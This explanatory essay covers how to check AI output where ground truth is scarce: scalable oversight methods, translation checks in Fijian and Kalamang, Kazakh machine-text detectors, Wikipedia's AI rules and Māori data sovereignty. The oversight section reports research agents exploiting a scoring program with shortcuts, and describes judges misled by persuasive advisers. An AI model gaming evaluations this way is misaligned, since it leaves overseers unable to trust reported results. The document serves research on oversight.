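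Model judges share mistakes to a worrying degree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that one grading model had confidently graded wrong. At least 96% of their 252 verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, and the middle verdict of the three was wrong on at least 82 of the 84 items. In all seven comparisons that used graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, which would produce the same pattern, and a developer needs an expert's fresh judgement to tell label errors from mistakes the judges share.

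Peer prediction has the same weakness. Payments based on other raters' reports can reward judges for all grading by fluency or sentence length, since each judge's report then predicts the others' well. Prelec's second question doesn't help if every model accepts *kana* and predicts that the others will too, because there is no surprising minority to find. Two linguists among a hundred models could form such a minority, but so could any two models that made the same odd mistake.

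Prediction-powered inference copes better with biased judges because it compares them with the expert instead of with each other. The Dawid-Skene method can get some of the same protection from a few items that a separate group of linguists has already settled. In the example above, if the models really were 97% accurate, each would misgrade fewer than one of 20 such items on average. At their true accuracy of 70%, each would misgrade about six and have less than a 1% chance of misgrading fewer than two.

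## Supervising models whose answers few people can judge

Whoever corrects a judge's grades must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and sometimes nobody available can do that for a whole answer. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers mostly have future systems in mind, but a clinic manager who can't read Fijian already faces this problem when a model writes a notice in Fijian.

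Most experiments recreate the problem by hiding a known answer from the supervisor and counting how often the supervisor gets it right. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it only works for questions that somebody has already settled. A question about an unrecorded Secoya remedy may have no known answer to check the supervisor against.

### Splitting a task into parts

In task decomposition, the supervisor breaks a hard question into easier ones, the model answers those, and the supervisor combines the answers. The model can then train to give the combined answer directly, which lets it help with harder questions in the next round. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried this in 2018 with a simple program in place of the human supervisor. They used algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, which divide cleanly into parts that each have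 a definite answer.

Real questions often don't split into parts that one person can judge reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every part, but experts may disagree about some of them. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Suppose a model describes how Secoya speakers use a pepper shrub and cites a report in Spanish. A botanist can check the plant's name, a librarian can find the report, and anyone who reads Spanish can compare it with the model's description. Only a Secoya speaker can confirm that people still use the plant this way. Confirming this is as hard as before, but the speaker only has to answer one question instead of reviewing a page of text.

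*AskQE* (2025) checks translations automatically by answering the same questions from the English original and from a back-translation (the translation turned back into English), then comparing the answers. The researchers planted errors in translations and had GPT-4 look for them in the back-translations. It found about 90% of the altered meanings and 87% of the omissions, so translating back had hidden roughly one error in ten before the questions could expose it. A small language may have no translation program that does as well.

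### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei first tested this in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, was right 89% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random.

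Later studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one 2024 study agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. This is a good reason not to rely on one persuasive model.

Debate has also had mixed results, especially when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested it on code and logic problems that a program could verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings, the judge checked far less once a critic joined, and debate did not help. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the gain with less computation.

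People may be better than weak models at judging debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on ten scientific and technological discoveries, and more than 40 with models as judges. People's judgements improved, but the models showed no comparable gains in most settings and sometimes got worse. A developer with no Fijian speakers to judge a debate therefore can't count on a weak model to do it.

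Weak judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges.

One side can settle a debate about San Francisco's deposit rate by quoting the city's notice. When the debate is about an unwritten remedy, there is no text to quote, so the judge can only pick the more convincing side, as raters do when they can't check an answer. Debate also won't expose a mistake with *kana* that both models make.

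### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model might also learn from a teacher that knows less than it does. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, using a small model to stand in for the human supervisor. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the design, researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

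gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If a teacher model gets 60% of answers right, a student trained on its labels gets 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 90%, then training on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-2-level teacher could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, using a training method that reinforced the student's own confident predictions.

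The student can do better than its teacher because it already knows a lot from pretraining, and because scattered mistakes are hard to imitate. But a teacher that always accepts *kana* teaches a simple, consistent rule, which the student can easily learn. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often did worse than their teachers when the data changed. For Fijian, that change could be as ordinary as moving from formal writing to a regional dialect. The researchers got better results by combining several weak teachers and learning how much to trust each.

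In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter teacher. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

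The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that held the correct labels. In the maths and coding tests, they found shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer to a maths problem because it was often right. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

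The 97% still means something, but it would be hard to repeat in Fijian. Without correct labels, a developer could train a student on a weak teacher's labels but could not calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered, or use that score to search for a better method.

### Drawing out what a model already knows

Unsupervised elicitation tries to do without a teacher's labels. Another team led by Burns introduced an early method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in 2022. It feeds a model a claim twice, once marked true and once marked false, and records the model's internal activity each time. It then looks for a pattern in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores, as a pattern that tracks truth should.

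Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, and searches for true-or-false labels that maximise this score:

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The setting α controls the balance between the two parts. Labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true counts as a contradiction. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. The table compares accuracy on three English tasks.

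| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels in the first two rows are the benchmarks' correct answers. Those in the last row come from crowdworkers, one per item, and ICM outperformed them. The researchers also trained a chat assistant, based on Claude Sonnet 4, without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

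A test designed to make the method fail is more relevant where ground truth is scarce. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the method to find the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because the model had not learned to associate good poems with the sun. Nor could the method recover a folk remedy that was missing from the training data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: these methods favour the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model, so they can organise what the model learned but can't add knowledge it lacks.

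They can also pick up the wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods classified them by political leaning instead. Their confidence was also about as high on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths. A developer with no labels to compare against might not notice any of these failures.

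Folk knowledge adds another difficulty. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that methods for finding truth inside a model probably find a mixture of facts and widely accepted beliefs. If such a method confirmed the silver test for poisonous mushrooms, it might be correctly detecting that many people believe in the test.

Comparing different models helps catch some errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family was as good as a much stronger one at flagging errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts, stronger checkers did better. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four models it compared were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions, and that models were often confident in their shared mistakes.

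### A translated health notice

Splitting the work is the most practical of these ideas for a small language. Suppose a clinic in Fiji has a model translate a notice for parents about caring for a child's wound, including doses of antibiotic syrup for two age groups. The risk of error depends heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* found errors that could affect care in 7% of Spanish sections, whether AI or professionals had translated them. In Somali, the rates were 92% for AI and 13% for professionals.

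The clinic could divide the check into three parts. A Fijian speaker reads the translation without the English and judges whether it sounds natural. A second speaker, who hasn't seen the English either, translates it back, and a nurse compares the result with the original. A program checks that every dose, unit and name appears in both versions.

In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) similarly judged fluency and meaning separately for Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. They had GPT-4.1 translate health and humanitarian sentences using a dictionary and example sentences. On a scale where 100% means judges chose the machine's version as often as a native speaker's, GPT-4.1 scored 35% for meaning but only 9% for fluency, a difference that a single grade would not have shown.

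The back-translator should be a person who did not work on the original translation. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) warns that when one model translates in both directions, the same biases may affect both translations, and *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that English words left untranslated match the original perfectly after back-translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites one study in which back-translation made 52 users more confident without improving their translations, but another in which it helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did.

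The choice of speaker also matters. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a linguist's judgments of translation quality had an agreement of 0.67 with those of a trained native speaker of Kokborok, a language of north-east India, but only 0.13 with those of an untrained native speaker. A clinic could go through a few practice sentences with its speaker before relying on the speaker's grades.

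The table shows which checks would probably catch five possible errors.

| Error | Speaker | Nurse with back-translation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kana* in place of *kania* | Yes | No | No |
| Doses for the two age groups swapped | No | Yes | No |
| 5 ml becomes 50 ml | No | Yes | Yes |
| "We" leaves out the parents | No | No | No |
| The English original has the wrong dose | No | Only by checking the dose itself | No |

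The fourth error is the hardest to catch. Suppose the English is "We must keep the wound dry", where "we" means the staff and the parents together. If the model translates "we" as *keitou*, which excludes the reader, the sentence still sounds natural, translates back into English as "We must keep the wound dry", and contains no number or name to check. But a parent could reasonably conclude that the staff will keep the wound dry.

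A notice can also pass because both speakers know a medical term that most parents don't. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, only 16% of people who read a Bengali booklet, translated either by machine or by professionals, correctly understood the aim of the treatment. The clinic should therefore ask a few parents to explain in their own words what they would do. Parents need no expertise to do this, and their answers could expose the mistake with "we".

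### Learning a language from one book

Health notices can show whether a system is safe for one purpose, but measuring progress requires a fixed test. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with about 200 speakers, had no published grammar until 2022, so models' training data contained almost none of it. Machine Translation from One Book, a test built by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, gives a model the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then has it translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

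The usual score for a translation, from 0 to 100, measures how many short letter sequences it shares with a reference translation. Shaw and colleagues report that an early system scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a linguist with the same kind of materials scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1 with the whole grammar book in its prompt, which made it seem that a model could learn the language by reading the book.

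In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and word pairs, then gave each part to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their version of the score also counts word order, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
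|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences, which made up less than a fifth of the text. Using the whole book instead of only the examples improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the extra vocabulary it contained. A small translation model trained on the example sentences scored 34.2, about the same as Gemini with the whole book. For a community with limited time, translating more sentences would probably improve machine translation more than describing more of the grammar.

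Grammatical information may still be useful for other tasks. Adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples made Gemini up to 3% better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones, which is closer to what a grammar checker does. Training may also teach models to use such materials better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate languages other than Kalamang with the help of dictionaries, examples and grammar passages, and rewarded it for better translations. Its score on translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same material reached only 28.6.

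The test can detect gains of this size with 100 sentences, 50 in each direction, but it can't reliably detect small differences. When Shaw and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the score was 56.7 with example sentences alone and 58.2 with the grammar added. Each score had a standard error of about three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Halving that error would take about four times as many sentences. The sentences are also short and easy, and Aycock and colleagues could not find proficient speakers to judge the translations. GPT-4.1 scored below 25 on the harder Kanuri sentences, though the language and materials were also different.

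A small test quickly loses its value if the answers leak. *Translation or Recitation?* found that overlap between training and test data, together with earlier exposure to a language, explained much of the variation in scores for languages with very little text. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the Kalamang test, prints no sample questions, to avoid leaking them. The grammar is free online, so newer models may already have been trained on it. A developer can look for signs of this by running the test without giving the model the grammar. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without it, but if a later model scored 50, the test would no longer show how well that model learns a new language.

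## Protecting authentic records and community authority

A collection of authentic text loses much of its value once nobody can tell which parts people wrote. Preventing this is easier than repairing it, because programs for detecting machine-written text make many mistakes in small languages. Someone also has to decide who may add to, correct or use a collection.

### Keeping a clean copy

An archive can protect its records in several ways, and each has a cost.

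| Protection | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copy | Later machine text getting into the collection | Making new copies, so that the record doesn't stop at one date |
| Authorship record | Confusion about who wrote a text and whether they used a machine | Contributors' time and some of their privacy |
| Separate storage of synthetic text | Developers mistaking machine output for authentic text | Keeping the label attached through every copy |
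| Test set kept off the web | Models memorising the answers | Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes |

Keeping a dated copy is the cheapest safeguard, since ten million words take up only about 60 megabytes. The archive can also publish a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a letter. Later users can then confirm that their copy is unchanged without the archive having to put the text online.

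However, an early date does not guarantee that a text is intact or that a person wrote it. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected 3,811 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using an old copy of Wikipedia and old crawls of news, educational and other websites. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged a sample of 52 and found only 33 acceptable. Twelve were broken or cut short, and five read like machine translation, which people were publishing long before ChatGPT. An authorship record could have identified those five, but only if the contributors had been honest about how they wrote them.

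Storing authentic text separately matters most when synthetic text far outnumbers it, as in the Maltese collection, which has 182 translated tokens for every native one. In the simple model of growing bias, a training set with 0.5% authentic text lets the bias reach 200 times the amount each new model adds. A developer who can tell the two kinds of text apart could train on equal quantities of each, which would limit the bias to twice the amount each new model adds but would mean discarding more than 99% of the translated text.

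A test kept private can still leak when somebody uses it. Testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it, so the test's owners need either a promise that the company won't keep the questions or a model they can run on their own computers.

### What detectors do to Kazakh

If nobody kept records, a developer may try a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Others learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds score each text and flag those above a threshold.

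The first method needs a model proficient in the language. When Ozaman used Qwen3-4B to score Kazakh, detection was no better than chance. Detection improved with Google's Gemma-4-E2B. Binoculars, a method that compares the scores of two related models, then caught half of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human-written ones.

A school or archive is more likely to download a ready-made detector. Ozaman tested five popular ones, all trained on English, and then built one for Kazakh. This detector, AINA-KK-Det, combines Binoculars with a classifier trained on Kazakh. The table applies some of the measured error rates to 1,000 passages, 50 of them machine-written.

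| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 950) | Machine passages flagged (of 50) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR (English) | 773 | 28 | 3% |
| Fakespot (English) | 242 | 18 | 7% |
| Kazakh classifier, default threshold | 72 | 49 | 41% |
| AINA-KK-Det | 9 | 42 | 83% |

Deleting everything the detector TMR flags would remove 81% of the human writing and raise the machine-written share from 5% to 11%, because TMR flags human text more often than machine text. Deleting what Fakespot flags would remove a quarter of the human writing and lower the machine-written share only to 4.3%. Deleting what AINA-KK-Det flags would remove about 1% of the human writing and lower the share to 0.8%.

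The figures for AINA-KK-Det slightly overstate its performance, because Ozaman chose the design while looking at the test results. On separate data, it flagged 1.5% of human passages. It also detected only 61% of the passages written by two models built for Kazakh, the kind a language community might use.

For the Kazakh classifier alone, choosing the threshold with local human writing cut false flags from 76 to 8 per 1,000 passages. This took 391 passages that the classifier had not trained on, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writing could still flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. A developer working in Fijian could probably find that many passages, but might have few left for training.

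In many small languages, machine translation is a bigger problem than chatbot text, and it is harder to detect. With the new threshold, the Kazakh classifier flagged only 7.9% of passages machine-translated from Russian. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained classifiers specifically to recognise translations. On longer passages of benchmark text, the better of two classifiers was 97% accurate in Afrikaans but only 75% in Swahili, where guessing would score 50%. All the translations came from systems whose output was in the classifiers' training data.

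Results for some other languages look much better. In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025), the best detector scored a random machine-written text above a random human one 99% of the time in Irish and 92% in Scottish Gaelic. *Who Wrote This?* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy in Hausa. But both papers tested detectors on the same kind of text they were trained on, and a detector that ranks texts well can still have a poor threshold. Ozaman's classifier ranked Kazakh passages correctly 99.8% of the time, yet at its default threshold it flagged 24% of 50-word excerpts of human writing.

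### Authentic writing that looks suspicious

Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian, cites research showing that detectors often attribute English essays by non-native speakers to machines. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a similar problem with the formulaic prose of academic literature reviews. Prayers, ritual formulas and public notices also repeat set phrases, so a filter might mistake them for machine text too. In Ozaman's test, AINA-KK-Det flagged 3.3% of human passages without digits and 0.5% of those with digits.

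A detector can therefore have a low overall error rate and still cause a serious loss. Suppose 2% of a Fijian collection is in a regional dialect, and a detector flags 1% of standard passages and 30% of dialect ones. Deleting the flagged passages would remove only 1.6% of the whole collection, but nearly a third of the dialect passages.

Mistakes can also cluster on particular websites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran detectors on older pages as a control and found clusters of false positives, apparently because the detectors were reacting to the sites' templates. An English collection can lose a website without much harm, but in a small language one newspaper or church may have published much of the available text. A safer filter would set flagged passages aside until a speaker of the language can read them.

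### Screening a whole collection

Judging a collection as a whole is easier in principle than judging each passage, because individual errors partly cancel. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) proposes a screening method that needs neither labelled machine text nor knowledge of which model wrote it. The method computes three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word frequencies fall off towards the rare end, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine text should have a less varied vocabulary, a faster fall-off in word frequencies and less disagreement between the models.

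The method compares these statistics with those of older human text, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of the collection's three statistics, μ is the list of their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how much they vary and move together in that text. If the statistics were unrelated and a collection's values were 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, its score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If two statistics usually move together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

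The results so far are modest. Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny collections from a few clean sentences and some templates. The scores correlated at 0.93 with the true share of synthetic text, but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. Because the templates were so repetitive, that one statistic was enough, and the test doesn't show whether the other two help with fluent text. On output from four small language models, the method ranked a generated document above a clean one 81% to 97% of the time, with only 12 documents of each kind per test.

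Setting the threshold was again difficult. The first threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean samples but flagged 21% in three of six subject areas. Setting it on a separate sample brought the rates down to between 4% and 7%. But most of these "human" samples also came from templates, so the rates for real documents may differ.

Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing the most suspicious parts of a collection would help a model learn eight invented facts. The model had already learned nearly all of them from the contaminated collection, so it had almost no room to improve. Removing 75% of the collection deleted some of the documents containing the facts, and the model remembered fewer facts.

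The tests covered only English. Ordinary writing in Greenlandic, which has very long words, contains far more distinct words than English writing does, so a developer would have to recalculate the clean averages from older Greenlandic text. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because screening a collection of ten million tokens would take only two or three days on one processor core, compared with 155 to 294 days for a billion.

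### Wikipedia's new rules

Wikipedia's editors have relied more on rules about how people write. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the English edition's volunteers accepted a new guideline on 20 March 2026 that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, after reports about AI text had overwhelmed them. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

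The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for small corrections to their own writing, provided they check the corrections and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article if they are fluent enough to check the result. According to Wikipedia's page on LLM-assisted translation, editors should keep raw translations in a personal or draft area and label them for review by someone skilled in both languages. The German edition adopted a ban in February 2026 that also exempts translation, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

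Making an exception for translation is risky even in a large Wikipedia edition. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation, OKA, whose paid translators pasted articles into chatbots. The English edition's rule also applies only to that edition, so the Fijian edition needs its own rule and reviewers for articles translated from English.

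Estimates of how much AI text reaches Wikipedia depend on detectors. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* cites a Princeton study that found AI text in about 5% of 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. Wiki Education, which helps students write Wikipedia articles, found a similar share in its own programmes, where the detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles created since 2022 (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*). Pangram flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), so detectors can work well on English of this kind. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the flagged share has fallen each term since staff began advising participants in mid-2025, although some students may have learned to avoid detection.

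WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, looks for suspicious text and checks its sources. 林承志 (2026) reports that English Wikipedia doesn't accept a detector score alone as grounds for fast deletion. Cleanup is slow because somebody has to read the cited sources, sometimes in several languages. In an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, which the paper describes, an AI-written passage cited real German and French sources that didn't support the text, and the French one was about a different organism.

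### What a handful of editors can copy

A small edition can't manage this kind of cleanup. Suppose three volunteers can each check two translated articles a day. One person with a chatbot could post 60 in an afternoon and give them ten days of work. The Greenlandic edition's single active administrator faced that kind of imbalance.

Rules that put the burden on the person adding text are more practical. A small edition could keep every translation in a draft area until a fluent speaker approves it, so a backlog would delay new articles rather than fill the encyclopedia with errors. It should also leave drafts out of the copies it offers to developers, who might otherwise train models on them.

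Wikipedia administrators can delete some articles without an expert's help. Since August 2025, those on the English edition have been able to quickly delete an article that still contains phrases a chatbot addressed to its user, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Even an administrator who doesn't read Fijian could find many such phrases with a search.

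Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further, allowing anyone to undo an editor's changes without reviewing each one if that editor has a history of AI use and meets certain other conditions. Whoever wants to restore a change has to check the text and its sources first. This saves a lot of time, but in an edition with few writers, it could also remove good work that nobody has time to restore.

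### Who may decide

Having the authority to say what is correct doesn't always mean having the authority to decide who may use that information. San Francisco's Rent Board can settle what the deposit rate is, but anyone may repeat the rate because it is public. Secoya speakers can confirm how they use a plant, and they may also have good reasons to keep that use private.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands and knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out one version in 2019, the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles for research data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A published report on a community's plant knowledge can meet every FAIR principle even if the community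 never agreed to its publication.

Consent from one speaker may not be enough. Shedlock argues in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* that information about a Māori family or tribe is inherently collective, because many people hold it. On this view, knowledge also changes meaning when nobody in the community vouches for it. A model that repeats a remedy word for word but omits who vouched for it leaves out part of what made the remedy trustworthy.

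Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has turned such ideas into a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Contributors to its archive keep ownership, and the licence forbids uses such as surveillance and discrimination. One version, the *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription service, leaves guardianship of a recording with whoever submitted it. They may let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the service if this is consistent with Māori custom.

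A licence binds the people who accept it and gives the owner grounds to object when others ignore it, but it can't stop a program from copying a public web page. Withdrawing consent later is also difficult, because deleting a recording from an archive doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Two Māori speech projects

Te Hiku needed many voices to build a program that transcribes Māori. Its archive already held decades of radio broadcasts, and *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) describes 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio collected since 2014. Elders' recordings came first, but the developers also needed recordings of children and second-language learners. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve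 and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the program is 92% accurate and does better than similar attempts by large technology companies. If that figure is the share of words transcribed correctly, about one word in 12 is still wrong. Accuracy depends on the recordings used in the test, since old radio tapes are usually harder to transcribe than someone reading a phrase aloud.

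The institution behind the recordings took decades to build, although the recording itself took only days. A treaty claim over radio spectrum paid for the speech research, and a government ministry then funded Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, those communities would keep control of their data. A language without a broadcaster, an archive or a treaty claim would have a much harder start.

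In the second, far smaller project, researchers Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, though developers typically recommend hundreds. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports a word error rate of 6.78%, which is good by industry standards. The error rate measures whether the words are intelligible, so a professional Māori evaluator also rated the voice's naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness throughout development, and 68 fluent speakers listened to both human and synthetic speech. The software can run offline on a local computer, so users don't have to send text to an outside company.

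These projects show that a community can build useful tools without giving up its data. Ground truth was also easier to get than it is for many tasks, because a fluent speaker can listen to a recording and correct the transcript. The same speaker may not be able to judge whether a chatbot's answer about medicine or law is correct.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects in Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut, including some led by governments and large technology companies. It finds both commendable practices and ethical failures, and argues that communities need real authority over such projects.

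### The costs of control

Withholding data can leave outside models weaker in a language, and many speakers will use those models anyway. It can also reduce the share of public text that is authentic. Suppose a language has ten million authentic words online and ten million machine-written ones. If its speakers withdraw half of the authentic text, the authentic share falls from one half to one third. In the simple model of growing bias, this raises the long-run bias from twice what each new model adds to three times that amount.

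A community can avoid some of this by dividing its material. It might release everyday writing, license recordings to developers it trusts, and keep restricted knowledge offline. Te Hiku offers a service built on its archive, which lets others benefit without copying the archive. But this helps only the people who use the service, and someone has to pay to keep it running.

Local control can also silence some members of a community. Te Hiku's mission statement concerns the Māori of its own region, and a single national authority might have favoured another variety. Even careful quality control can exclude a dialect if either of two reviewers can reject a sentence, as in *M-GATE*. If 20% of a language's linguists accept a dialect form and the others always object, two randomly chosen reviewers would both accept a sentence containing it only 4% of the time. Recording each reviewer's dialect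 and keeping disputed sentences in a separate file would preserve the form without calling it standard.

Finally, exercising authority takes time. Suppose a language has five qualified linguists who can each spare four hours a week. At three minutes per judgement, they can make 400 judgements a week. Ten developers who each want 500 would occupy them for more than 12 weeks, and developers would soon make new requests for new models. A community body could coordinate these requests, charge for the work and maintain one private test for everyone. Ordinary speakers can do some of the work, such as reading phrases aloud. Te Hiku's campaign collected 300 hours of speech this way, about seven minutes per person who signed up. But developers with questions about a rare verb or a restricted remedy would still have to wait for one of the few people who can answer them.
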